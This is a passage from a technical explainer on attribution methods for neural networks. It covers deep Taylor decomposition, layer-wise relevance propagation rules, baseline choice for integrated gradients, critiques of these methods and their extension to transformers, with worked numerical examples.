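Montavon and colleagues replaced this one difficult expansion with many easy ones. They first worked out the method for a network with one hidden layer, which they call a detection-pooling network:

hⱼ = max(0, Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ)

f = Σⱼ hⱼ

The hidden units detect features, and the output adds up their activations. Every bias bⱼ must be zero or negative, so that an all-zero input gives an output of zero. The two-unit network has this form, with both biases at zero.

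The first expansion divides the output among the hidden units. A root is a set of activations that add up to zero, and because a ReLU can't produce negative values, every activation must be zero. The derivative of the output with respect to each activation is 1, so each hidden unit's relevance equals its activation:

Rⱼ = hⱼ

At (2, 1), h₁ again receives 3 and h₂ receives 0.

The next step expands each hidden unit separately, with a root point of its own. A single ReLU is flat where it is inactive and linear where it is active, so its roots are easy to find and the expansion has no remainder. We start at the input and move in a straight line along some direction v until the unit's sum reaches zero. Feature i changes the sum in proportion to vᵢwᵢⱼ, so its share of the unit's relevance is

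vᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ vₖwₖⱼ

The slope is undefined at the point where the ReLU switches off, so the expansion uses the slope just on the active side of that point. The remaining choice is v, which Montavon and colleagues base on the values that the inputs can take.

If the inputs can be any real numbers, the search can go straight to the nearest root. The direction is then the unit's weight vector, which gives the w² rule:

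Rᵢ = Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ² / Σₖ wₖⱼ²) × Rⱼ

The weights of h₁ are 2 and −1, so the shares are 4/5 and 1/5 and the scores are (2.4, 0.6). The root is (0.8, 1.6), where h₁ = 2 × 0.8 − 1.6 = 0.

However, the nearest root may contain values the inputs can't take. For a unit with weights (1, 2) and no bias, the root nearest to the input (3, 1) is (2, −1). If the inputs are ReLU outputs, the value −1 is impossible because ReLU outputs are never negative.

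For inputs that are never negative, Montavon and colleagues therefore shrink the features with positive weights towards zero and leave the others unchanged. Once the shrinking features reach zero, only negative contributions remain, so the unit must have switched off by then. This gives the z⁺ rule:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ⁺) × Rⱼ

where wᵢⱼ⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. For h₁, only x₁ has a positive weight, so the root is (0.5, 1) and the scores are (3, 0). For non-negative inputs, this is the αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0, so the derivation gives a reason for one of the rules that researchers had been setting by hand.

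Pixels have both a lowest value l and a highest value u. The bounded-pixel rule, which Montavon and colleagues write as zᴮ, moves pixels with positive weights towards l and pixels with negative weights towards u, assuming that l ≤ 0 ≤ u:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (qᵢⱼ / Σₖ qₖⱼ) × Rⱼ, where qᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ − lᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ − uᵢwᵢⱼ⁻

and wᵢⱼ⁻ is the weight if it is negative and zero otherwise. If both features in the example range from 0 to 3, then q is 4 for x₁ and −1 + 3 = 2 for x₂. The root is (1, 2) and the scores are (2, 1).

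Montavon and colleagues call a heatmapping method conservative if it satisfies conservation for every input, positive if its scores are never negative, and consistent if it is both.

A consistent method must produce an empty heatmap when the output is zero, because non-negative scores can add up to zero only if they are all zero. Gradient×input can break this requirement because its positive and negative scores can cancel.

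Montavon and colleagues proved that all three rules are consistent for detection-pooling networks, provided the inputs are in the range each rule assumes. In their proof, each hidden unit's shares are non-negative and add up to one, so the unit passes on exactly its own relevance. The only exception is a zero denominator, which means that no input contributes positively to the unit. Because the unit's bias is not positive either, the unit is then inactive and has no relevance to pass on. A positive bias would break this argument by activating a unit without any support from its inputs.

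### For, against or irrelevant

Whether the second feature, x₂, counts for or against the prediction at (2, 1) depends on the rule. Its score is positive under w², zero under z⁺, and negative under gradient×input.

| Rule | Reference point for h₁ | Scores at (2, 1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule, same as gradient×input | (0, 0) | (4, −1) | 3 |
| w² | (0.8, 1.6) | (2.4, 0.6) | 3 |
| z⁺ | (0.5, 1) | (3, 0) | 3 |
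| Bounded pixels, range 0 to 3 | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | 3 |
| ε rule, ε = 1 | (0.5, 0.25) | (3, −0.75) | 2.25 |
| γ rule, γ = 1 | (0.29, 0.57) | (3.43, −0.43) | 3 |
| αβ rule, α = 2, β = 1 | None | (6, −3) | 3 |

All three sets of scores correctly describe h₁, but they differ because each method compares the input with a different reference point. Gradient×input compares x₂ = 1 with x₂ = 0. Raising x₂ from 0 to 1 lowers the output, so x₂ gets a negative score. The w² rule compares x₂ = 1 with x₂ = 1.6. The output is higher at the lower value, so x₂ gets a positive score. The z⁺ rule leaves x₂ at 1, so x₂ gets a score of zero.

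A score of zero under the z⁺ rule therefore doesn't mean that x₂ had no effect. If x₂ were 0 instead of 1, h₁ would be 4 and x₁ would get a score of 4. The negative influence of x₂ appears only as a lower score for x₁, and the heatmap doesn't show that x₂ caused it.

Each root point is also a root for only one unit, so the network's output may not be zero there. At (0.8, 1.6), for example, h₁ is zero but h₂ has become active, and the network's output is 0.8. Finding a root for each unit is much easier than finding one for the whole network, but the scores no longer compare the input with a single alternative input where the output is zero.

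Two rules in the table, the ε rule and the γ rule, can keep some negative evidence. Samek and colleagues show that the ε rule corresponds to an expansion at a point between the origin and the input. With ε = 1, h₁ is still 0.75 at that point, which equals the relevance missing from the sum. The γ rule, which they attribute to *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2019), strengthens positive contributions by replacing each weight w in the basic rule with w + γw⁺. It equals the basic rule at γ = 0, and as γ grows, the scores in the example move from (4, −1) towards (3, 0).

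According to Samek and colleagues, the αβ rule has a deep Taylor derivation only for α = 1 and β = 0. The common choice of α = 2 and β = 1 is set by hand, although they reported in 2016 that it gave sharp heatmaps for many networks.

### From one hidden layer to many

The derivation so far relies on a simple formula for each hidden unit's relevance, which in the one-layer network is its activation. In a deeper network, a unit's relevance also depends on the layers above. A unit that detects wheels is relevant to the "scooter" score only if later layers use the wheels as evidence for a scooter. To continue the expansion downwards, Montavon and colleagues approximate this relevance with a formula that uses only the activations in the layer below. They call such a formula a relevance model and propose two kinds.

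The min-max relevance model is a small detection-pooling network trained to predict a unit's relevance. It also receives the relevances from the layer above, which act as a negative bias and keep a detector off unless something in the higher layer matches what it detects. The rules for one-layer networks then apply directly. But the scores add up only approximately, depending on how well the model predicts the true relevance, and the extra training is inconvenient for a large network.

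The training-free model assumes instead that a unit's relevance is its activation multiplied by a positive constant:

Rⱼ = hⱼ × cⱼ

For the output unit, the constant is 1. Multiplying a ReLU by a positive constant makes it steeper or flatter but doesn't move its roots, and the constant cancels when we compute the shares. The z⁺ rule can therefore divide Rⱼ exactly as before. The result for a unit i in the layer below can be rearranged as

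Rᵢ = xᵢ × cᵢ, where cᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ⁺Rⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ⁺

with the outer sum covering the whole fraction. This is again an activation multiplied by a positive number. If we can treat cᵢ as constant too, the same step works for the next layer down, and so on to the input.

But cᵢ is not constant, because both Rⱼ and the denominator depend on the activations. In their tutorial, Montavon and colleagues argue that the dependence on any one activation is weak because two nested sums dilute it. This is plausible for layers with hundreds of units, but they give no bound on the error. In the two-unit network, the sums have too few terms to dilute it much. When only h₁ is active and both features are positive, c₁ equals 2 − x₂/x₁, which falls from 1.5 at (2, 1) to 1 at (2, 2).

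If the assumption fails, the z⁺ scores still add up to the output, because each unit's shares still add up to one. But it becomes doubtful whether each step can be interpreted as a Taylor expansion of the relevance. The chosen root points may also be invalid. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* notes that zero, which the basic rule uses as its root point, is not a valid root in general.

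The original argument requires the z⁺ rule in every layer except the first, which can use the bounded-pixel rule for pixel inputs or the w² rule for arbitrary real inputs. Samek and colleagues later argued that the relevance keeps its product form under the basic, ε and γ rules, so the higher layers can also use those.

Pooling layers, which summarise a group of activations in one number, need a separate rule. Montavon and colleagues divide the relevance in proportion to the activations in the group. For layers that keep only the largest activation, Bach and colleagues give all the relevance to that activation. If a group contains 3 and 2.9 and has relevance 5.9, the first rule assigns 3 and 2.9, and the second assigns 5.9 and 0. Under the second rule, a tiny change in the input could move the entire 5.9 from one unit to the other. Attention layers, which multiply activations by one another,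 need further rules.

### The computation in practice

For the z⁺ rule, the tutorial by Montavon and colleagues reduces each layer to four operations:

1. Run the layer forward with its negative weights and biases set to zero.
2. Divide each upper unit's relevance by the result.
3. Pass these ratios backwards through the positive weights.
4. Multiply what arrives at each lower unit by its activation.

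For h₁ at (2, 1), the first step gives 2 × 2 = 4 and the second gives 3/4 = 0.75. Passing this back through the weight of 2 gives 1.5, and multiplying by x₁ = 2 gives the score of 3. x₂ receives no relevance from h₁ because the weight between them is negative, and h₂ has no relevance to pass back. The first and third steps are ordinary forward and gradient computations, so existing software can perform them efficiently. Explaining the whole network takes about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass.

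The tutorial also has a slightly deeper example, a ReLU network that computes max(x₁, x₂) for non-negative inputs:

f = max(0, 0.5a + 0.5b + 0.5c)

a = max(0, x₁ − x₂), b = max(0, x₂ − x₁), c = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

At (3, 2), the output is 3 and the hidden activations are a = 1, b = 0 and c = 5. The z⁺ rule first gives 0.5 to a and 2.5 to c. The relevance of a goes entirely to x₁, because x₂ has a negative weight in a. The relevance of c divides in the ratio 3 to 2, so x₁ gets another 1.5 and x₂ gets 1. The final scores are 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂.

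Gradient×input gives (3, 0) at the same point, because the output depends only on the larger feature. The methods differ most when the features are nearly equal. If the input moves slightly, from (3, 2.9) to (2.9, 3), gradient×input jumps from (3, 0) to (0, 3), while the z⁺ scores only move from (1.55, 1.45) to (1.45, 1.55). Montavon and colleagues consider this smoothness an advantage, because nearly identical inputs with nearly identical outputs should have similar explanations. The drawback is that x₂ gets almost half of the score at (3, 2.9), even though lowering it to zero would leave the output at 3.

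### The first experiments

In 2015, Montavon and colleagues tested the rules on images of two handwritten digits side by side, taken from the standard MNIST collection. The network had to detect whether an image contained a digit from 0 to 3, which always appeared next to a distractor from 4 to 9. Each image measured 28×56 pixels, with values from −0.5 for black to 1.5 for white.

Montavon and colleagues trained a detection-pooling network with 400 hidden units and no positive biases to output 100 if a target digit was present and 0 if not. With fixed scores instead of class probabilities, there is roughly the same amount of relevance to distribute for every correctly detected digit, and almost none for an image without a target digit.

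They compared four methods: the squared gradient, a Taylor expansion of the whole network near its closest root, deep Taylor decomposition with the w² rule, and deep Taylor decomposition with the bounded-pixel rule. For the whole-network expansion, they used the nearest point at which the output had fallen below a tenth of its original value, rather than requiring an exact root.

| Method | Appearance of the map | Sum of the scores |
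|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient | Uneven and incomplete, with considerable relevance at the empty image border | Not designed to match the output |
| Taylor expansion of the whole network | Selective, but parts of the digit missing | Well below the output |
| Deep Taylor, w² | Blurred and not fully aligned with the digit | Equal to the output |
| Deep Taylor, bounded pixels | Blurred, but complete and well aligned | Equal to the output |

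All four methods placed most of the relevance on the target digit rather than the distractor. The w² maps probably align poorly because the w² rule divides a hidden unit's relevance in the same proportions whatever the pixel values, and only the amount changes from image to image. The bounded-pixel rule also accounts for how far each pixel is from black or white.

The matching sums confirm that the implementation worked, but they are weak evidence for the explanations because the proofs already guarantee them. The main evidence for the bounded-pixel rule is therefore how the maps look. Readers can partly check the maps against the task, because the distractor never determines the correct answer. But the network may still have used the distractor, and a map that correctly showed this would have looked worse.

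A second experiment used the same task with a deeper network. Its first 400 detectors fed into 100 pooling units, each summing four detectors, and these fed into another 400 detectors and then the output. The squared gradient and the whole-network expansion now produced noisy, incomplete maps. Deep Taylor maps remained complete and looked much like those for the shallower network. The trained relevance model conserved the output approximately, while the training-free one conserved it exactly. Their maps were of similar quality, so the extra training brought no visible benefit.

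Montavon and colleagues then applied the training-free method to CaffeNet and GoogleNet, two image classifiers trained on data from the ImageNet competitions of 2012 and 2014. Searching for a root of the whole network required too much computation for networks this large. They used the bounded-pixel rule in the first layer and the z⁺ rule in all later ones.

The two real networks did not meet all the conditions of the derivation. Both had positive biases, so Montavon and colleagues treated each bias as an extra unit that could receive relevance, and some of the score therefore never reached the pixels. They also skipped the normalisation layers, which rescale activations, during the backward pass. Their later tutorial recommends training networks with zero or negative biases and with pooling layers that add or average, which fit the derivation better, but this does not help someone who needs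 to explain an existing network.

The demonstration used photographs from Pixabay and Wikimedia Commons. The deep Taylor maps highlighted a shark's dorsal fin, the flame above some matchsticks, the wheels of a motorcycle and both frogs in another picture. The squared gradient put most of its relevance on a few pixels. Deep Taylor was less successful with overlapping sheep against a background of the same colour and with a scooter on a busy city street, where much of the relevance went to the background. Montavon and colleagues attribute this to confusion in both the network and the explanation method, but the pictures alone don't show how much each contributed.

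They judged the GoogleNet maps better than the CaffeNet ones because more of the relevance was on the important parts of the object, and linked this to GoogleNet's higher accuracy. That is a reasonable guess about the networks, but using the comparison to test the method requires assuming that an accurate network uses the parts a person would consider important.

The comparison with hand-set rules had mixed results. The αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, but its maps were too sparse on GoogleNet and contained a lot of negative relevance on the digits. Deep Taylor maps looked similar across all the networks without adjustment. With suitable constants, however, the hand-set rules produced sharper maps, put very little relevance on irrelevant parts of the image and were less prone to a grid-like pattern caused by the spacing of the first layer's filters. Montavon and colleagues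 acknowledged these advantages of the older rules but could not yet explain them.

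## Choosing the baseline, root point and propagation rule

Integrated gradients needs a baseline, deep Taylor decomposition needs a root point for every unit, and relevance propagation needs a rule for every layer. The user has to choose all of these, and a different choice can change the size and even the sign of the scores while the network and its prediction stay the same.

### Baselines for integrated gradients

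With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives (4, −1) for the two-unit network at (2, 1). Suppose we move the baseline to (0, 3). The points on the line to the input are now (2α, 3 − 2α), so the sum inside h₁ is 6α − 3 and the sum inside h₂ is 3 − 4α. Therefore, h₁ switches on at α = 0.5 and h₂ switches off at α = 0.75.

| Part of the line | Active units | Gradient | Share of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
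| α from 0 to 0.5 | h₂ only | (−1, 1) | 0.5 |
| α from 0.5 to 0.75 | h₁ and h₂ | (1, 0) | 0.25 |
| α from 0.75 to 1 | h₁ only | (2, −1) | 0.25 |

The average derivative for x₁ is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.25, and for x₂ it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.25. From baseline to input, x₁ changes by 2 and x₂ by −2, so the scores are (0.5, −0.5).

These scores add up to 0 because the network's output is 3 at both ends of the line. They correctly account for the zero difference in output between the two inputs, but they do not explain where the output of 3 comes from. A user can detect this problem by checking whether the output at the baseline is close to zero.

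A baseline is meant to represent an input without the information the network uses. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) connects the choice of baseline to what it means for a feature to be missing. That question has at least four common answers for a photograph.

A black image is the simplest baseline, and Sundararajan and colleagues suggested it for image recognition. But black pixels then get a score of zero, as with gradient×input, even if the prediction depends on their being black.

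Using the average of the training images as the baseline moves this blind spot from black pixels to pixels of average colour. The average image also doesn't look like a real photograph, so the network's output for it may mean little.

A blurred copy of the input, used as the baseline, keeps the input's colours and large shapes, so the scores measure what the fine detail adds. A smooth area such as a clear sky scores close to zero because blurring barely changes it. If the network can still recognise the object in the blurred copy, much of the output remains unexplained.

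Expected gradients, the fourth option, draws many baselines from the training images and averages the resulting attributions. This avoids automatically giving zero attribution to pixels that match a single baseline's colour, but the computation grows with the number of baselines. According to *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023), the method often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background. This is probably because a photograph's background usually differs from those of the sampled images, and the method multiplies the gradient by that difference.

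We can try all four on the two-unit network if we treat x₁ and x₂ as neighbouring pixels and suppose that the training data consist of just (0, 0) and (0, 3). Blurring then replaces both pixels with their average.

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Scores at (2, 1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, (0, 0) | 0 | (4, −1) | 3 |
| Mean, (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | (1.47, 0.03) | 1.5 |
| Blurred, (1.5, 1.5) | 1.5 | (1, 0.5) | 1.5 |
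| Sampled, average over (0, 0) and (0, 3) | 1.5 on average | (2.25, −0.75) | 1.5 |

The last three choices explain the same total but differ on whether x₂ counts for or against the prediction. This also happens in real networks. Sarpong and Commey report, citing Sturmfels and colleagues, that a zero baseline and a mean baseline can give opposite signs to most features of the same input.

Sarpong and Commey call the zero baseline "almost always wrong" for images and prefer a blurred or average one. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that different baselines answer different questions. If they do, an attribution's dependence on the baseline is a problem only when researchers fail to state which baseline they used, or when they present the result as the only correct attribution. A black baseline is a poor choice for explaining how a network recognises a black cat, but it may be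 a good one for a bright object on a dark background.

### The constant-shift test

Some baselines make the explanation depend on how the data happen to be stored. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested this with two networks that differ only in how they encode their input. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. For the other network, they subtracted 1 from every pixel and changed the biases of the first layer to compensate:

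new bias = old bias − Σᵢ wᵢmᵢ

where mᵢ is the shift of pixel i, here −1. Every unit then computes the same value as before. The two networks have the same weights, outputs and gradients for every digit, so Kindermans and colleagues argue that their heatmaps should also be the same. They call this requirement input invariance.

The plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed, because neither uses the pixel values directly. Gradient×input, integrated gradients with a zero baseline, and relevance propagation with a zero root point all failed. Integrated gradients passed with a black baseline, defined as the lowest pixel value in the dataset, because this value moved from 0 to −1 along with the images. SmoothGrad had the same outcome as the method it averaged.

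The same thing happens in the two-unit network if we store x₂ with 1 subtracted. The input (2, 1) becomes (2, 0), and the adjusted units are h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁ + 1). The output is still 3 and the gradient is still (2, −1). But gradient×input changes from (4, −1) to (4, 0), and integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) changes from (4, −1) to (2, 0). Moving the baseline to (0, −1), which is the old (0, 0) in the new encoding, restores (4, −1).

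Kindermans and colleagues then shifted each pixel by a different amount. When the shift was a checkerboard pattern, the checkerboard appeared in the heatmaps of gradient×input, relevance propagation and integrated gradients with either baseline. They also calculated a shift that would make the gradient×input heatmap look like a cat, and limited it to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. The same methods then produced heatmaps of a cat for an image of a digit.

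Deep Taylor decomposition passed all these tests when Kindermans and colleagues chose its root points with PatternAttribution, which estimates from the training data how the inputs vary together with each unit's output. Adding a constant to every image doesn't change how they vary together, so the root point moves with the data.

The black baseline failed on the checkerboard because it used one value for the whole image, while the shift differed from pixel to pixel. If we apply the same shift to the baseline as to the images, integrated gradients gives the same scores as before. Mean and sampled baselines shift automatically because they are computed from the shifted data. A blurred baseline follows a uniform shift but not a checkerboard, because blurring smears the pattern. The test therefore counts more against baselines that stay fixed when the encoding changes than against integrated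 gradients itself. Producing the cat also required control over the preprocessing. Anyone would notice the cat in an image, but Kindermans and colleagues point out that a similar distortion in an audio or language model could easily escape inspection.

### Root points and linear regions

A more basic difficulty with deep Taylor decomposition is that a first-order Taylor expansion of a ReLU network is guaranteed to be exact only if the root point and the input are in the same linear region, because the gradient may be different elsewhere. Sixt and Landgraf, in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, proved that expanding layer by layer does not remove this restriction. At each layer, the root points must lie in the region where the rest of the network, from that layer to the output, has a constant gradient.

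The standard rules do not enforce this condition. In the previous section, h₂ is active at both the w² root (0.8, 1.6) and the z⁺ root (0.5, 1), so neither root lies in the linear region of (2, 1), where only h₁ is active. The network outputs 0.8 and 0.5 at these roots instead of zero.

For a network with one hidden layer, the condition is stricter than it needs to be. The method expands only h₁, which stays linear while it is active, whatever h₂ does. Sixt and Landgraf accept any root point at which the unit is still active. The difficulty becomes serious in deeper networks, where a unit's relevance is its activation times a factor that the method treats as constant. Sixt and Landgraf note that this factor could be approximately constant if the root point stayed in the input's linear region, but nothing in the method keeps it there.

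Few root points meet the condition for the whole network. In the example, (0, 0) is the only point without negative values that has an output of zero and lies in the region of (2, 1) or on its border. Expanding there gives (4, −1), the same as gradient×input.

Sixt and Landgraf proved a general version of this result. If the root points stay the same when the input moves slightly, the scores are

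R(x) = R(x̃) + ∇f(x) × (x − x̃)

where ∇f(x) is the gradient and the multiplication is feature by feature. This is gradient×input measured from the root point x̃ instead of from zero. A root point that is fixed within each linear region would be a natural and efficient choice, but the scores could then jump at the borders just as the gradient does. Montavon and colleagues had developed deep Taylor decomposition partly to avoid the noise of the gradient.

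The alternative is to let the root point depend on the input, as the w² and z⁺ rules do. Each step then expands a relevance that depends on how the root point in the layer above changes with the input, and the theory hardly restricts this change. Suppose the output equals a single activation a = 2x₁ − x₂, which is 3 at (2, 1). If the root point for a is always 1, the unit's relevance is a − 1. If the root point is 2a − 5, which is also 1 when a = 3, the relevance is a − (2a − 5) = 5 − a. Both relevances equal 2 at the explained input, but the first rises with a and the second falls. Expanding them at (0, 0) in the next step therefore gives opposite attributions, (4, −1) and (−4, 1).

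Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the theory could justify any explanation. This is true of the general recursive definition, but Montavon and colleagues also wanted scores to be non-negative and to add up to the output. Neither set of scores in this example meets these requirements. They exclude most arbitrary root points but still allow the w², z⁺ and bounded-pixel rules, which give different scores for the same prediction.

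Sixt and Landgraf also checked how often the rules break the condition. They built a three-layer network with ten inputs, ten units per layer, random weights and no positive biases, then computed the root points for 1,000 random inputs. For the γ rule with γ = 1, the gradient at the root point matched the gradient at the input in 38.70% of cases. In 13.85%, the network's output was the same at both points, so comparing them could not explain the output. The basic, w² and z⁺ rules also had root points where the gradient differed from the gradient at the input.

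Matching gradients are necessary but not sufficient for two points to share a linear region, so the true figure may be below 38.70%. However, the network was tiny and untrained, so the test doesn't show how often the rules fail on a trained image classifier. Its purpose was to show that the method offers no guarantee, and one counterexample is enough for that. Sixt and Landgraf expect larger networks to do worse because the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth.

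The result matters because other researchers had cited the theory as a reason to trust the heatmaps. Deep Taylor decomposition's developers do not appear to have published a direct reply.

### Rules chosen layer by layer

The best way to defend relevance propagation is to treat its rules as tools that suit different parts of a network, and to judge them by the explanations they produce. This defence doesn't depend on Taylor expansions. The 2019 chapter *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* recommends combining the basic, ε and γ rules. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) similarly uses the ε rule near the output, the γ rule in the middle and the bounded-pixel rule near the input.

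Researchers call such mixtures composite rules. *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (2023) notes that the basic rule usually produces a noisy map when used in every layer, so users generally keep it for the upper layers. It preserves negative evidence, which helps separate one class from another. The γ and z⁺ rules favour positive contributions, so they are less sensitive to the many contributions that nearly cancel in the lower layers.

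Kohlbrenner and colleagues proposed a simpler composite in 2020, which uses the basic rule in the fully connected layers near the output and the αβ rule in the convolutional layers below. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) describes this as a suggested "best practice" for deep convolutional networks. It also describes a variant that adds a flat rule in the lowest layers, where each unit divides its relevance equally among its inputs. Sixt and Landgraf acknowledge that the composite improves on using z⁺ throughout, because its maps change when the user asks about another class. But they point out that it relies on convolutional networks mixing distant parts of the image very little.

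Rules that work well for one convolutional network do not always suit another. The αβ constants that worked well on CaffeNet did not suit the deeper GoogleNet, where Montavon and colleagues report that α = 1 and β = 0 was more stable. Another decision is how to redistribute biases. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) lists this and the choice of root point as the two central design choices in deep Taylor work.

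Judging rules by their results is reasonable if the test doesn't depend on what the user expects to see. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), for example, compares uniform and mixed rules on questions about images in which the relevant objects are known. The 2019 chapter advises users to ask which kind of explanation a person finds most understandable, which is a weaker standard. If someone picks the rules that highlight the scooter most clearly, the map is no longer evidence that the network used the scooter.

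Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) give the rules a different mathematical foundation in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*. They treat relevance as a flow from the output back to the inputs, with nothing gained or lost on the way, and select whichever of these flows is closest to a reference flow that the user derives from the forward pass. They prove that this flow is unique and that the basic, αβ and z⁺ rules are special cases. The basic rule uses the signed contributions as its reference, while z⁺ uses only the positive ones.

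This derivation uses no root points, so the objection about linear regions does not apply to it. But it leaves the choice of reference open, so it does not resolve the disagreement between (4, −1) and (3, 0). Gibaru and Nyiri measure some practical consequences of the choice. On the image classifier VGG-16, random changes to the image with a standard deviation of 0.00001 changed the basic rule's map by 1.5% and the other rules' maps by 0.06% to 0.11%. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer network whose hidden values can be negative, the z⁺ rule lost part of the output.

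### How often explanations disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use explanation methods. Of these, 22 said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. Almost all considered the raw scores of different methods incomparable. They counted explanations as disagreeing when the top features, their order or their signs differed.

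Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures and compared six methods: the gradient, gradient×input, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP estimates how much adding each feature changes the prediction, averaged over all possible orders of adding the features.

One study compared explanations of a neural network that predicts a risk score on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the feature rankings were negatively correlated for at least several defendants. The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient×input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. Much of the disagreement arises because the first pair measures the prediction's sensitivity to each feature, while the second decomposes the prediction into contributions from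 the features.

The methods disagreed more when there were more features. For a network that sorts news texts by topic, Krishna and colleagues compared the 11 words that each method ranked highest. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of these words had the same rank in both. For the image classifier ResNet-18, the pixel rankings of integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of only 0.001, but LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored segments of the image instead of pixels, had a correlation of 0.90.

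Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and asked which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option and gradient×input in 7.0%. About a third of the reasons participants gave concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is risky because people then reject the explanations that could reveal unexpected behaviour. One participant noticed that gradient×input gave weight only to age and race, and took this as a possible sign of biased data.

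Fourteen participants said they also encountered such disagreements in their own work. Half of them resolved the disagreements with personal rules of thumb, 36% had no way to resolve them, and only 14% suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful to the model.

Sarpong and Commey propose checking for simpler causes before treating a disagreement as real. They suggest that users first check that both methods explain the same output and score the same kind of feature, then compare the baselines and the ways of representing a missing feature, and measure each method's numerical error. By this standard, many of the differences that Krishna and colleagues found are not contradictions, but they are still a problem for a user who sees two heatmaps and does not know that they measure different things.

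### What to report with a heatmap

Sarpong and Commey also offer a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. They illustrate it with integrated gradients on an image classifier.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and explained output | ResNet-50, class score before softmax |
| Features and how the map displays them | Single pixels |
| Baseline | The input, blurred with a standard deviation of 30 pixels |
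| Meaning of a missing feature | Its value in the baseline |
| Path or sampling method | Straight line, 200 steps |
| Mathematical properties | Completeness and five others |
| Numerical error | Below 1%, compared with 2,000 steps |
| Check that the map depends on the model | Passed with randomised weights |
| Faithfulness and stability | One measure of each |
| Known weaknesses | Saturation, unrealistic images along the path |

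The checklist is a proposal, not an agreed standard. Its own example doesn't state whether the map shows signed or absolute scores, although that is on the checklist. The checklist also fits integrated gradients better than relevance propagation. Sarpong and Commey list the conservation rule among the five choices that define an attribution method, but none of the ten items covers it. To make a deep Taylor heatmap reproducible, researchers would also have to report the rule and constants for each layer, and how they treated biases, pooling and normalisation.

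## Applying relevance propagation to transformers and language models

Researchers developed the rules described so far mainly for ReLU networks. Most language models and many newer image classifiers are transformers, which contain operations that these rules handle badly.

A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as words, pieces of words or patches of an image, and represents each one by a list of numbers. Attention updates a token with a weighted average of information from several tokens:

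y = Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ

The value vᵢ is the information that token i supplies, and the attention weight pᵢ is its share of the average. The network computes the matching score qᵢ by multiplying a query from the token it is updating by a key from token i. Softmax then turns the matching scores into attention weights, just as it turns class scores into probabilities.

Suppose two tokens have matching scores of 1.1 and 0 and values of 4 and 2. The attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so y = 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 = 3.5. If y is the output, the total relevance to divide is 3.5.

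### Where the ReLU rules fail

An ordinary layer multiplies each input by a fixed weight, so the input can receive all the relevance of the product. Attention multiplies attention weights by values, and both depend on the input. The basic rule treats each factor in turn as if the other were fixed. It gives 3 and 0.5 to the attention weights and another 3 and 0.5 to the values, a total of 7 instead of 3.5. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) prove in *AttnLRP* that the rule always doubles the relevance.

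Softmax causes a different problem because its outputs are not zero even when its inputs are all zero. If two matching scores are both 0, each still gets a weight of 0.5. A rule that forces all the relevance onto the inputs can therefore assign some to an input of zero, and the next step divides by a number close to zero. In an example with the language model LLaMa 2-7b, two earlier methods that force conservation produced scores as large as 10¹⁵, while AttnLRP's scores stayed between −4 and 4.

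Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and divides the result by √(Var + ε), where Var is their variance and ε is a tiny constant. Doubling all the numbers hardly changes the output. The sum of the gradient×input scores measures the effect of this kind of scaling, so it is close to zero. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) proved that the share of relevance that remains is 1 − Var/(Var + ε). With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.000001, this share is about one millionth.

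Attention on its own ignores word order, so transformers either add a position vector to each token's embedding or use the position to alter the queries and keys. According to *Revisiting LRP*, earlier propagation methods for transformers leave out position information, which breaks conservation and loses the relevance that belongs to positions. The paper proposes attributing relevance to positions as well.

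### Treating attention weights and normalisation as constants

Ali and colleagues avoid the first three problems by recording the attention weights and the normalisation factor 1/√(Var + ε) in the forward pass and treating them as constants in the backward pass. This makes attention and normalisation linear, so the basic rule applies to them. In the example, the tokens receive relevance of 3 and 0.5 through their values, and the queries and keys receive none.

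The method needs little new code, only a command that stops gradients from passing through the frozen quantities. Ordinary gradient×input then gives the scores. Ali and colleagues note that this takes no longer than gradient×input on the original network and is usually faster, because there are fewer derivatives to compute.

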